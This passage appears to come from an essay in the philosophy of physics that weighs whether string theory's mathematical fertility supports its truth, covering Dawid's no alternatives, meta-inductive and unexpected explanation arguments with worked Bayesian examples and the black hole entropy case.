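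In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalised gauge theory, and theories of their type now describe every force except gravity. These theories have also led to much new mathematics. In 1983 Simon Donaldson used solutions of the Yang–Mills equations to study four-dimensional spaces. His work, combined with Michael Freedman's, implies that calculus works differently in some spaces that have the same topology as ordinary four-dimensional space. This is impossible in every other number of dimensions. In *String Theory*, Woit considers the main concepts of the standard model among the deepest in modern mathematics, and finds the model far more elegant than string theory.

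Physicists relied on quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades before anyone proved that it exists, meaning that precise mathematical axioms for such a theory can all hold at once. 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, explains that they normally used well-tested approximations and simulations. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks, exists in four dimensions. OpenAI sent the proof to a committee chaired by David Gross, which withheld it while checking it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, but that the submission passed the stronger tests they devised. They also criticise the submission for not properly crediting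 the earlier work it relies on.

At the end of November, nobody had proved that Yang–Mills theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) notes that a million-dollar prize is still on offer. The existence proof gives physicists little new reason to think that the theory describes the strong force, because they had long accepted that on experimental evidence.

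### Correct answers from unrealistic theories

Several of the most celebrated results that physicists have brought to mathematics since the 1980s come from quantum field theory rather than string theory. One of them concerns knots. In 1984 Vaughan Jones discovered a way to assign a polynomial to every knot, such that knots with different polynomials are certainly different. For example, the trefoil, the simplest knot, has a left-handed and a right-handed form. Their polynomials are

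$$t^{-1}+t^{-3}-t^{-4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t+t^3-t^4$$

so no amount of pulling will turn one into the other. A few years later mathematicians used the Jones polynomial to prove some of Tait's conjectures. But Jones's definition depended on a flat representation of the knot, and nobody knew what the polynomial meant in three dimensions.

Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, found an answer in 1989 using Chern–Simons theory, a quantum field theory with three dimensions. For a knot $K$, he considered the average

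$$\langle W_K\rangle = \frac{\int \mathcal{D}A\; e^{ikS(A)}\,W_K(A)}{\int \mathcal{D}A\; e^{ikS(A)}}$$

The integrals run over all possible fields $A$. $W_K(A)$ measures what happens to a charged particle that travels once around the knot $K$. The number $k$ is a whole number, and $S(A)$ determines how much each field contributes. Distances do not appear in $S(A)$, so the average can depend only on how $K$ is knotted. For a suitable kind of field, the average equals the Jones polynomial at $t=e^{2\pi i/(k+2)}$, apart from a standard factor. Witten's method also gave mathematicians new ways to tell three-dimensional spaces apart.

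In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Witten worked out how a highly supersymmetric Yang–Mills theory behaves at low energies. Witten then argued that a much simpler set of equations should contain the same information about four-dimensional spaces as Donaldson's. Within months, mathematicians had used the new equations to simplify many of Donaldson's proofs and to settle an old conjecture of René Thom. The conjecture concerns surfaces in the complex projective plane, a four-dimensional space. A smooth algebraic curve of degree $d$ in this space is a surface with $(d-1)(d-2)/2$ holes, and Thom had conjectured that no smooth surface of the same topological class has fewer.

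Experiments support quantum field theory in general, but they do not support these two theories as accounts of the fundamental forces. Chern–Simons theory has only three dimensions, although it does help to describe thin layers of electrons in strong magnetic fields. Seiberg and Witten chose their theory because its extra symmetry made it possible to solve. Both are the kind of example Smolin's argument needed, since they produce correct and surprising mathematics without describing the fundamental forces. Unrealistic theories might even produce more good mathematics than realistic ones, because extra symmetry makes a theory easier to solve and the world does not seem to have that much of it.

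Rickles could reply that the framework matters, not the particular theory. Quantum field theory is a fertile framework, and one version of it, the standard model, describes nature. This is probably the best historical support for his view, but it is a single case. It is also hard to separate from string theory, because physicists describe a moving string with a quantum field theory on the two-dimensional surface it sweeps out. Mirror symmetry is an equivalence between two such theories, so some of the credit Rickles gives to strings may belong to field theory.

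Other results are more closely connected to string theory. Around 1990 Witten was studying gravity in two dimensions, which is also a very simple string theory. One can calculate with it by adding up surfaces made of small polygons, or by using certain numbers that describe the space of all possible shapes of a surface. Witten conjectured that the two methods agree. The first was known to lead to the Korteweg–de Vries equation, published in 1895 to describe waves in shallow canals, so the numbers from the second should obey it too. Kontsevich soon proved that they do. This string theory is a toy model, without the ten dimensions or the particles of the theory that might describe our world.

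A more recent result concerns cubic fourfolds, the four-dimensional spaces (in complex dimensions) that one gets by setting a polynomial of degree three in six coordinates equal to zero. As with the quintic, coordinates that differ only by an overall factor describe the same point. Such a space is *rational* if ratios of polynomials in four free parameters describe almost every point exactly once. A circle is rational in this sense, because a single parameter $t$ gives all but one of its points:

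$$x=\frac{1-t^2}{1+t^2}, \qquad y=\frac{2t}{1+t^2}$$

*Birational Invariants from Hodge Structures and Quantum Multiplication* (Katzarkov, Kontsevich and colleagues, 2025) proved that most cubic fourfolds are not rational, as mathematicians had long suspected. The proof uses counts of curves to break the structure of a space into pieces. If a fourfold is rational, all its pieces must come from spaces of at most two complex dimensions, but a typical cubic fourfold has a piece that cannot come from such a space. *On the irrationality of cubic fourfolds* (Guéré, 2026) extends the result by showing that every smooth rational cubic fourfold shares part of its structure with a K3 surface, a lower-dimensional relative of the Calabi–Yau spaces.

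This kind of curve counting grew out of the work on mirror symmetry, so string theory deserves some credit for the proof. But the proof is ordinary mathematics and assumes nothing about strings. String theorists also didn't predict the answer in advance, although they had done so for the quintic. The result shows that mathematicians got powerful tools from string theory, much as they got the study of knots from vortex theory.

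### Other explanations of fertility

In *A critical look at strings*, Rovelli (2011) declines to comment on string theory's value to mathematics. However, his point about the effort spent on the theory could apply to its mathematical successes as well as to its uses elsewhere in physics.

Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher working for a year on any mathematically rich theory has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a striking piece of mathematics. Twelve people working for 20 years would then have about a 21 per cent chance of producing at least one, while a thousand people working for 40 years could expect to produce 40. The larger group's theory would look far more fertile, even though the two theories were equally rich and neither needed to be true. Rickles does not compare string theory's successes with the amount of work that went into them, so he has not shown that the theory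 is unusually fertile.

A large group's effort can explain why it finds many results, but not why an argument about strings gives the right number of cubic curves. Getting the right number requires sound methods, but it doesn't require a true theory of nature, as Chern–Simons theory shows.

Talent may matter as well as effort. Three of the results above owe a great deal to Witten, who in 1990 became the first physicist to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A theory that attracts people this talented will probably produce good mathematics whether or not it is true. Vortex theory also attracted some of the most talented physicists of its time.

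A lack of experiments might even make a theory more mathematically fertile. Kragh writes that many vortex theorists treated the difficulty of deriving anything observable as a challenge, which only made the theory more appealing. Tait thought it might keep Europe's best mathematicians busy for two or three generations. Kragh sees a strong resemblance to string theory, which he illustrates by taking a late twentieth-century passage by Witten about how close string theory is to its final form and replacing the word "string" with "vortex". He also acknowledges differences, for example that far more people work on string theory and that they do not use it to argue for a Creator. Isolation from experiment is not necessary for fertility, however, since gauge theory produced excellent mathematics while experimenters were testing it.

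### Why the record gives no success rate

The table lists the main theories discussed here.

| Theory | Mathematics it led to | Physical fate |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex atoms (1867) | Knot tables, theorems about ideal fluids | Abandoned by about 1890 |
| General relativity (1915) | New ideas in geometry, positive mass theorem | Passed many precise tests |
| Weyl's theory (1918) | A new kind of geometry | Failed, but led to gauge theory |
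| Yang–Mills theory (1954) | Donaldson's results on four-dimensional spaces | Describes the strong and weak forces |
| Chern–Simons theory | Explanation of the Jones polynomial | Not a theory of fundamental forces, but useful for some materials |
| Seiberg and Witten's supersymmetric theory (1994) | Simpler equations for four-dimensional spaces | Not a realistic theory |
| String theory | Curve counts, tools used on cubic fourfolds | Unknown |

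Calculating a success rate from these rows would be a mistake, partly because the result depends on how we divide them up. Weyl's 1918 theory failed but its central idea survived, so his row could count as either a failure or a success. If we count frameworks instead of theories, three of the rows become a single success for quantum field theory.

The theories discussed here were also chosen partly because they are famous. Kragh describes a 1988 project that tested philosophers' rules about scientific progress against sixteen historical cases, and complains that different cases would have led to different results. He also warns that we remember successes better than failures because the victors write history. This bias can affect judgments about fertility in either direction. People forget fertile theories that failed, which makes fertility look like a more reliable sign of truth than it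 is. But they also forget false theories that left nothing behind, which makes false theories look more fertile than they are. People might have forgotten vortex atoms too if knot theory had not survived.

Above all, the table leaves out theories that produced little new mathematics. Some of these were true. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli correctly suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries away energy in radioactive decay, and this needed hardly any new mathematics. Others were false, such as the theory in which Arthur Eddington tried to calculate the constants of nature by pure reasoning. When measurements disagreed with his values, he blamed the measurements. Kragh classes his theory among the "unproductive mistakes" of physics.

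To tell whether fertility, the production of good mathematics, is a sign of truth, we also need to know about the theories that weren't fertile. Suppose a complete list of fertile theories contains seven true ones and three false ones. If history contains 20 true theories and 30 false ones altogether, then 35 per cent of the true theories are fertile and only 10 per cent of the false ones, so fertility is evidence of truth. But if there are 20 true theories and only five false ones, then 60 per cent of the false theories are fertile, compared with 35 per cent of the true ones, and fertility is evidence against a theory.

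## What are Dawid's three arguments, and does mathematical success fit them?

History does not tell us how often fertile theories turn out to be right, so anyone who treats fertility as evidence needs some other reason to connect it with viability. Dawid asks for such a reason whenever someone offers non-empirical evidence. He thinks he can give one for three arguments that string theorists often use, which his 2017 paper states roughly as follows:

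- The no alternatives argument: scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves a given problem, and have not found one.
- The meta-inductive argument: theories in the same field that met certain conditions tended to succeed when experimenters tested them, and the new theory meets those conditions too.
- The unexpected explanation argument: physicists developed the theory to solve one problem, then found that it also explains things they had not set out to explain.

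In an interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM Magazine*, Dawid applied all three arguments to string theory. He said that no other theory unifies gravity with the gauge theories of particle physics, and that particle physics has a strong record of predictive success. He added that the simple assumption that elementary objects are extended has helped clarify far more questions than anyone could have expected.

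### The hypothesis behind all three

String theory predicts none of these observations, so Dawid looks for a further hypothesis, $Y$, that would lead us to expect them and would also make the theory more likely to be viable. This limited-alternatives hypothesis states that few or no other theories could account for the data in the field.

$Y$ concerns only theories that meet the usual standards of science, and it ignores differences that no experiment within a stated range could reveal. If the range is collisions up to the Planck energy, two theories that agree about all of them count as one. Without these limits $Y$ would look false because, as Huggett notes, logic alone allows many different sets of axioms to imply the same facts. Some of these sets only add superfluous assumptions to a familiar theory, and others contain irregular laws that no physicist would accept.

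According to Dawid, people who trust a theory's untested predictions already assume a limit on underdetermination, which $Y$ represents. He described the two extreme cases to Marshall. Physicists have no chance of having picked the viable theory if it is the only viable one among infinitely many that fit the data, but they are certain to have it if only one theory is possible and a viable theory exists at all.

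An invented example shows what happens in between. Suppose that either two theories are possible in some field or a hundred are, that one of them is viable, and that physicists have found one at random. Call the viability of their theory $H$. If the probability that only two theories are possible is 0.2, then

$$P(H) = 0.2\times\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8\times\tfrac{1}{100} = 0.108$$

Suppose we observe something that has a probability of 0.9 if only two theories are possible and 0.3 if a hundred are. As in the umbrella example, which used the same numbers, the probability that only two are possible rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and $P(H)$ rises to about 0.22. Two more independent observations of the same strength would raise $P(H)$ to 0.35 and then 0.44.

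The probability can never exceed 0.5 in this example, because even complete certainty about $Y$ leaves one rival. Mathematical success can also raise a theory's probability only up to a limit, but that limit is much lower, because a great many theories may be mathematically sound and still wrong about our world. Dawid's choice of hypothesis therefore allows his arguments to raise the probability much further.

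$Y$ would lead us to expect two of the observations. If no alternatives exist, nobody can find any, an idea that Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger have turned into a theorem. If physicists in a field have usually had few theories to choose from, a good share of their choices should have passed later tests.

### Fewer theories than problems

Dawid admits that the unexpected explanation argument is less straightforward. He compares the number of possible theories in a field with the number of problems that need solving. If there are many more theories than problems, there is no particular reason to expect a theory that solves one problem to solve another. If there are far fewer theories than problems, each theory should solve several. If only one theory is possible, it has to solve them all.

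To put numbers on this, imagine a field with twelve problems and $k$ possible theories. Assume that exactly one of the theories solves each problem, and that knowing which theory solves one problem tells us nothing about which solves the others. Physicists build a theory for one problem. The probability that it also solves at least one of the other eleven is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{11}$$

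This is about 99 per cent with three possible theories and less than 1 per cent with 1,200. An unexpected success would then be more than a hundred times as likely if possible theories were scarce.

That figure depends on the assumption that the problems are unrelated. If any theory that solves the first problem must also solve the second, the extra success is certain whatever $k$ is, so it is no evidence about the number of theories. Dawid recognises that unexpected explanations may come from deeper connections between the problems rather than from anything special about the theory.

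### Counting the states of a black hole

String theorists regard the calculation of black hole entropy as one of their greatest successes, and it is a good test case for the argument. An object's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states it could be in. Bekenstein and Hawking's formula says that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of the area of its horizon, in units based on the Planck length. The horizon is the surface around the black hole that nothing inside can escape through. The formula does not specify what the states are. In general relativity, a black hole has no features except its mass, charge and spin, so it seems to have no microscopic states to count.

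Strominger and Vafa, in *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy*, counted them for a class of black holes in five dimensions. These black holes carry two kinds of charge. Writing $Q$ for one of them and $N$ for half the square of the other, the area of the horizon is $8\pi\sqrt{QN}$, and a quarter of this is

$$S_{BH} = 2\pi\sqrt{QN}$$

They then considered a different object with the same charges, a collection of D-branes wrapped around the curled-up dimensions. D-branes are surfaces on which strings can end. This collection carries $Q$ units of momentum around a circle, and its many vibrations can share out the momentum in different ways. For large $n$, the number of ways to share $n$ units grows as

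$$e^{2\pi\sqrt{nc/6}}$$

where $c$ measures how many independent kinds of vibration there are. (With $c=1$, this is roughly how fast the number of ways to write $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers grows.) For these branes $n=Q$ and $c=6(N+1)$, so the logarithm is

$$S_{count} = 2\pi\sqrt{Q(N+1)}$$

The two results differ only by the 1 next to $N$. The difference is half a per cent when $N$ is 100 and 0.00005 per cent when $N$ is a million. Both calculations are reliable only for large charges, so closer agreement could not be expected. The agreement includes the factor of a quarter, which Strominger and Vafa did not insert to make the results match.

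However, *Emergence and Correspondence for String Theory Black Holes* (2019) points out that the two calculations apply under different conditions. When strings interact weakly, there are branes but no black hole. As the interaction gets stronger, the same object should become a black hole, but then nobody can count its states directly. Strominger and Vafa relied on supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter and forces, to guarantee that the count they needed stays the same as the interaction gets stronger.

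This guarantee is available because the black holes are special. De Haro, van Dongen and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory*, identify three idealisations in the argument. The black holes are extremal, meaning that they have as much charge as their mass allows, which gives them a temperature of zero. They also exist in five dimensions, and the calculation uses approximations. De Haro and colleagues consider the approximations harmless, but they take the other two idealisations more seriously and say that the result might have been a "mere curiosity" if nobody had been able to extend it.

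Physicists soon extended the original calculation. In February 1996 Curtis Callan and Juan Maldacena treated black holes slightly away from the extremal case and recovered the temperature that Hawking had predicted. Another group extended the calculation to spinning black holes that month, and on 11 March two groups independently published a version for four dimensions. In 1997 Maldacena, Strominger and Witten also matched the first quantum correction to the formula. These extensions make it hard to dismiss the original agreement as luck. But Callan and Maldacena's black holes lack the full protection of supersymmetry, so it is less clear why their comparison works. Black holes in the sky have almost no charge, and most are far from the well-understood extremal case.

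Other approaches get the same answer, which is an even more serious difficulty for the unexpected explanation argument. In *Symmetries, Horizons, and Black Hole Entropy* (2007), the physicist Carlip lists several, which count very different states. One is loop quantum gravity, although its result depends on a poorly understood number called the Immirzi parameter. In *Black Hole Entropy and the Problem of Universality*, Carlip adds that Hawking's original calculation needed no detailed assumptions about quantum gravity. He suggests that something in the classical theory of black holes may fix the number of states, whatever the states are. *Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2014) gives an explanation it calls "cynical", that perhaps researchers publish only those quantum theories that give the expected formula.

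If Carlip is right, this is a case of related problems. Any theory that gets gravity right at large distances and has quantum states to count may be more or less bound to produce the factor of one quarter, however many such theories exist. *No alternative to proliferation* argues that the only way to find out whether this is so is to build rival theories that share the general principle and see whether they explain the same thing. Physicists have partly done this for black hole entropy, and several rival theories do produce the quarter.

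String theorists can reply that their agreement is more detailed, since it covers the quantum correction as well as the quarter. They also did not need an adjustable number like the Immirzi parameter. But Carlip's 2008 paper of the same title criticizes string theory for delivering the formula "one black hole at a time". Each new type of black hole needs its own calculation, and the simple relation between entropy and area appears only at the end. The result is therefore better evidence that string theory is a consistent quantum theory of gravity than that it has few rivals.

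### How the arguments support one another

Dawid does not think any of the three arguments is strong enough alone. Scientists may have failed to find alternatives because they were not clever or diligent enough to find the ones that exist, an explanation he calls $U$. Someone who initially thought $U$ fairly likely and $Y$ very unlikely would take a failed search mostly as evidence for $U$. The record of past successes helps little without a reason to think the new theory belongs in the same category as the old ones. Unexpected explanations may come from connections between problems, as they seem to in the case of black holes.

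He solves this by using the arguments together. A record of success helps decide between $Y$ and $U$, because stupidity or laziness could explain why physicists found no alternatives but not why the theories they settled on kept passing tests. The search for alternatives helps decide which past theories are relevant. If past theories without known rivals have tended to succeed, their record counts in favor of a new theory that also has none.

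String theory makes this last step harder because it is much more difficult and less complete than the standard model. Physicists who could judge the alternatives to the standard model may not understand quantum gravity well enough to do the same there. Dawid also uses unexpected explanations to address this problem. If physicists understand the new field well enough to discover that one idea solves several problems, they probably understand it well enough for the older record to be relevant. He concludes that string theory needs all three arguments. Two may be enough for less extreme cases, according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023).

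If each argument needs another to make it work, a fault in one weakens the rest. The arguments then can't be combined like the three observations in the invented example, which raised the probability of viability from 0.108 to 0.44 only because they were independent. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid give the example of MOND, a theory that explains the rotation of galaxies by changing Newton's laws, without the invisible dark matter that most astronomers assume. MOND's supporters point to its unexpected successes, but De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that these don't show a scarcity of theories, because dark matter is a known alternative. Critics of string theory can make a similar reply about black hole entropy, with loop quantum gravity as the known alternative. String theorists answer that loop quantum gravity is not a true alternative, since it doesn't unify gravity with the other forces.

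### Three conditions for useful evidence

Dawid generalises from these cases to three conditions that non-empirical evidence should meet if it is to carry much weight:

1. It should consist of observations about the external world, and not only about scientists and their theories.
2. There should be a hypothesis at a higher level, such as $Y$, that predicts the observation and is positively correlated with the theory's viability.
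3. The theory should make empirical predictions, at least once people understand it fully.

The first condition excludes a theory's beauty and a famous physicist's gut feeling, because nobody has a precise measure of either. Worse, Dawid argues, inferring viability from beauty alone means assuming, without checking, that beautiful theories tend to be viable. He allows that beauty may help individual scientists choose what to work on, but denies that it gives everyone else a reason to trust the result.

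The wording of this condition is awkward, because a failed search for alternatives looks very much like a fact about scientists and their theories. Dawid seems to mean that the observation must be contingent, so that it could have turned out differently and we have to look at what happened. Studying a theory's equations can tell us whether it is elegant, but not whether a thirty-year search will find a rival.

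The third condition follows from his decision to speak of viability and not truth, since theories that predict nothing are trivially viable.

### Dawid's verdict on fertility

Dawid applies the conditions to Rickles's proposal in the same paper. He accepts that fertility meets the first, since it is a contingent fact about research that thinking about strings led to new mathematics. String theory should also meet the third. The second is the problem, because Dawid finds it hard to think of any hypothesis that predicts fertility, and harder still to find one that also favours viable theories over others.

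One possible explanation is that theories are fertile because the world is complex, but he objects that a more complex world might be even more fertile. His example is a nineteenth-century mathematician who found it fruitful to think about spaces with very many dimensions precisely because they went beyond anything physically realistic. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, since geometry of that kind later became part of general relativity, and string theory needs ten dimensions. But the mathematics was fruitful long before anyone had a physical use for it, and its value didn't depend on finding one.

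He says it is "by no means a foregone conclusion" that anyone will find a suitable hypothesis, and until someone does, he considers the significance of fertility doubtful. He stops short of calling fertility irrelevant, which matters because one hypothesis, that string theory's mathematics is sound, does meet the literal wording of his second condition. But that hypothesis correlates too weakly with viability to provide the significant confirmation Dawid wants.

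Treating the curve count as an unexpected explanation may not avoid the problem. *No alternative to proliferation* objects that the beautiful applications in mathematics could count in this way only if we had already agreed that string theory explains gravity and the other forces. Otherwise, the argument is a "non sequitur". This is because the comparison between theories and problems concerns problems that some physical theory has to solve, and a scarcity of physical theories gives us no obvious reason to expect help with geometry.

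### Could another hypothesis do the job?

Dawid does not work through a list of candidates, but we can test three that come close to things physicists have said.

Perhaps only a few consistent frameworks for fundamental physics exist. *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* reports that Witten has made a related argument in public, that serious, consistent extensions of our best theories are rare and so deserve attention. The hypothesis that few consistent frameworks exist is closely related to $Y$, and it would make string theory more likely to be viable. But it does not clearly predict fertility, because even the only consistent quantum theory of gravity could still be mathematically dull.

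Mathematical fertility may still be some evidence that frameworks are scarce, because when strict conditions have only a few solutions, those solutions often turn up in many parts of mathematics, as the five regular solids do. Suppose a theory has a 60 per cent chance of being fertile if frameworks are scarce and a 50 per cent chance if they are plentiful. In the earlier example with two or a hundred theories, fertility would raise the probability of viability from 0.108 to 0.123, whereas an observation that clearly favoured scarcity raised it to 0.22.

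Another possibility is that nature is mathematically rich, so the right theory of it must be too. In a review of Dawid's book on her blog, Backreaction (2015), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes that physicists use mathematics because they have observed that it describes nature very well. That is a good reason to use mathematics, but supporters of every theory of quantum gravity use it, so the observation doesn't show whether an especially fertile theory is more likely to be right than its rivals.

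Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, provide a way to test this. They ask when the discovery of a unified theory should increase our trust in it, and note that their reasoning also works for other features of a theory. For a feature $X$, let $F$ be the discovery of a theory with $X$ that fits the present data, and let $T$ be the claim that the viable theory has $X$. Let $E_X$ be the claim that at least one theory with $X$ fits the data, whether or not it is viable. With some simplifying assumptions,

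$$P(T|F) = \frac{P(T)}{P(T)+P(\neg T)\,P(E_X|\neg T)}$$

The discovery is strong evidence if a theory with $X$ would be unlikely to fit the data unless the viable theory also had $X$. Their clearest example comes from 1974, when Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit the patterns of a single larger symmetry. Only about 3 per cent of plausible lists of particles would do so. If someone had given such a unified theory a 3 per cent chance beforehand, the discovery would have raised it to 49 per cent. Unifying many facts is not impressive in a conspiracy theory, because people can construct one to fit almost any set of facts.

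Now let $X$ be mathematical fertility, and suppose there is an even chance that the viable theory is fertile. If fertile theories that fit the data were rare when the viable theory was not fertile, with $P(E_X|\neg T)=0.1$, finding one would raise that chance to 91 per cent. If they were common in that case, with a probability of 0.9, the chance would rise only to 53 per cent. Dawid's remark about more complex worlds is a reason to choose a high value for $P(E_X|\neg T)$. So is the success of Chern–Simons theory and Seiberg and Witten's supersymmetric theory, although neither is an exact parallel, because neither fits the data as a theory of the fundamental forces.

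Even a probability of 91 per cent would only be the probability that *some* fertile theory is viable. To conclude that string theory is that theory, we would also need to know that it has few fertile rivals, so we would again depend on the no alternatives argument. Castellani and colleagues themselves report that convincing examples other than unification are "more difficult to find than one might initially think".

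The most promising hypothesis is that string theorists reason reliably even where experiments cannot correct them. Unlike the other two, it clearly predicts their success with the quintic, because people who were fooling themselves would probably have got the number of cubics wrong.

Reliable reasoning makes Dawid's arguments easier to apply, though it does not make string theory viable, since people can reason well about a theory that does not describe our world. All three arguments assume that string theory is at least a promising solution to the problem of quantum gravity, and that assumption rests largely on calculations that nobody has made rigorous. The curve count gives outsiders some reason to trust those calculations. Its role is similar to that of unexpected explanations when Dawid uses them to show that physicists understand their field.

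It is less useful against $U$, the hypothesis that physicists have missed the alternatives. Candelas and his colleagues showed that they could answer a very hard question within string theory, but inventing a different theory takes other skills. People who have spent their careers on string theory may not be the most likely to have them.

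## What does the failure to find alternatives show?

The no alternatives argument depends on how many rival theories physicists have overlooked, and their success with the quintic is a poor guide to that number. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failed search for rivals raises a theory's probability, under assumptions that most people would accept. Their theorem doesn't determine the size of the increase, which for string theory could be anything from very large to almost zero.

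### The theorem

The theorem uses four variables:

- $T$: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- $F$: scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative and have not found one.
- $N$: the number of alternatives that meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions for some set of future experiments. (The paper calls this number $Y$.)
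- $D$: the difficulty of the problem, which includes everything else that affects the search, such as how clever the scientists are and what mathematics they have.

String theory does not predict that physicists will fail to find rivals, so $T$ and $F$ are connected indirectly, through $N$. In the talk slides *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Hartmann (2016) compares $N$ to smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease although neither causes the other.

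Dawid and colleagues count theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, as one theory. Before the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, physicists trusted the general mechanism behind it because they knew of no alternative, but they did not particularly trust any one model of that mechanism. By this standard, string theory is a single theory, despite its $10^{500}$ or more configurations.

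The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. If we already know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one tells us nothing more about the theory: $P(T|F,N=k)=P(T|N=k)$.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives: $P(D=j|N=k)=P(D=j)$.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. In symbols, $f_{kj}=P(F|N=k,D=j)$ never rises with $k$ and never falls with $j$.
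4. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists already have an adequate theory, so $t_k=P(T|N=k)$ never rises with $k$.
5. The number of alternatives makes a real difference somewhere. For at least two numbers $i<k$ that we consider possible, $t_i>t_k$, and $f_{ij}>f_{kj}$ at some possible level of difficulty $j$.

It follows that $P(T|F)>P(T)$. To see why, write $y_k$ for $P(N=k)$ and $d_j$ for $P(D=j)$. A little algebra gives

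$$P(T\ \text{and}\ F)-P(T)P(F)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k,j} d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

Each term compares two possible numbers of alternatives, $i$ and $k$. Neither bracket can be negative if $k$ is larger, and neither can be positive if $k$ is smaller, so their product is never negative. By the fifth assumption, at least one term is positive. Dividing by $P(F)$ gives the result.

The proof also works if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are. Dawid and colleagues call someone who is certain a "dogmatic skeptic". But Hartmann points out that the proof also fails for someone who is certain of any fixed number. Someone who is sure that string theory has exactly three rivals learns nothing about the theory from the failure to find them.

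The expected number of alternatives can be a misleading guide to how far to trust a theory. Dawid and colleagues show that someone can be almost sure that a theory has few rivals, and completely sure that the number is finite, while the expected number is still infinite. This happens if the small remaining probability falls off slowly enough as the number of rivals grows. A failed search can make the expected number finite, for example if the probability that the search fails when there are $k$ rivals is proportional to $1/k$. But trust in the theory depends on the probability that rivals are few, which may already have been high before the search.

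Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists. Someone who accepts the proof still has to ask how much the failure to find alternatives raises the theory's probability.

### How much support?

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a theory has either no alternatives or many, and that $P(N=0)=0.1$. If it has none, it has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate, and if it has many, a 10 per cent chance. Then

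$$P(T)=0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$$

The 90 per cent is not 100 because the field's requirements might be mistaken, in which case even the only theory that meets them could be wrong. (Hartmann's simplified version of the theorem does set this figure at 100 per cent.)

If there are no alternatives, $F$ is certain. If there are many, let $m$ be the probability that scientists miss them all. Then

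$$P(T|F)=\frac{0.09+0.09m}{0.1+0.9m}$$

The failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.18 to 0.52 if $m=0.1$, but only to 0.25 if $m=0.5$ and to 0.19 if $m=0.9$. The strength of the argument therefore depends on $m$, the probability that scientists would miss rivals that exist. Hartmann acknowledges that anyone who uses the argument needs evidence that scientists would have found a rival if there were one.

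The failed search cannot provide that evidence, and it instead makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with $m=0.1$, or hard, with $m=0.9$. On average $m$ is 0.5, so $T$ again rises from 0.18 to 0.25. But the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.83. In this example, the search is better evidence that the problem is too hard for physicists than that their theory is right. Dawid and colleagues accept that this can happen, which is one reason Dawid also appeals to a field's past successes. In a later paper, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid maintains that a successful field can reasonably start from probabilities that make the argument significant.

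The assumption that difficulty is unrelated to the number of alternatives is also open to doubt. *A Note on “The No Alternatives Argument”* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general theorem that does without it, and explores the argument's limitations. Some restriction has to remain, however, as another invented example shows. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be one of two kinds:

- easy, with one alternative that scientists have a 10 per cent chance of missing;
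- hard, with 99 alternatives that they have a 60 per cent chance of missing.

If scientists found their theory at random among those possible, it starts with a probability of $0.5\times\frac{1}{2}+0.5\times\frac{1}{100}$, or about 0.26. After a failed search, it is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1\times\frac{1}{2}+0.5\times0.6\times\frac{1}{100}}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.6}=0.08$$

The failure now counts *against* the theory, because it suggests that the problem is hard, and harder problems allow more rival theories. Quantum gravity could be like this, because the lack of data leaves room for many theories and the mathematics makes each one difficult to construct.

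### Do scientists usually miss rivals?

In the version of his argument that Mizrahi quotes, the philosopher Kyle Stanford observes that past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories. He infers that present scientists fail in the same way, and that we should not believe their theories insofar as they reached them by eliminating the alternatives they could think of. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, had no serious rival for about two centuries, although general relativity would have fitted the same observations.

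If Stanford is right, $m$ is high and the no alternatives argument is weak. But Dawid's argument requires a long and serious search for alternatives, and not all of Stanford's cases involve one. Few people had reason to look for a replacement for Newton's theory while it was working. Newton's theory also still gives the right answers for bridges and footballs. The rival that nobody had thought of makes nearly the same predictions in the regime where people had tested Newton's theory.

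That gives string theorists little reassurance, because their theory's distinctive predictions lie almost entirely outside the tested regime. It is also unclear how hard physicists have looked for rivals. Most string theorists spend their careers developing string theory, and their work has shown that it is very hard to change the theory without making it inconsistent. But that work could miss a theory built on different principles. The physicists best placed to find such a theory are the minority who work on other approaches to quantum gravity, and they think they have already found one.

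### Are the rivals really rivals?

Loop quantum gravity applies quantum theory directly to the geometry of space, without strings or extra dimensions. In this theory, areas come in discrete steps, the smallest of which is comparable to the square of the Planck length.

Another approach, asymptotic safety, keeps gravity as an ordinary quantum field theory. Steven Weinberg suggested in the 1970s that the trouble at short distances might cure itself, because the strength of gravity levels off instead of growing without limit as the distance $d$ shrinks. A simple approximation is

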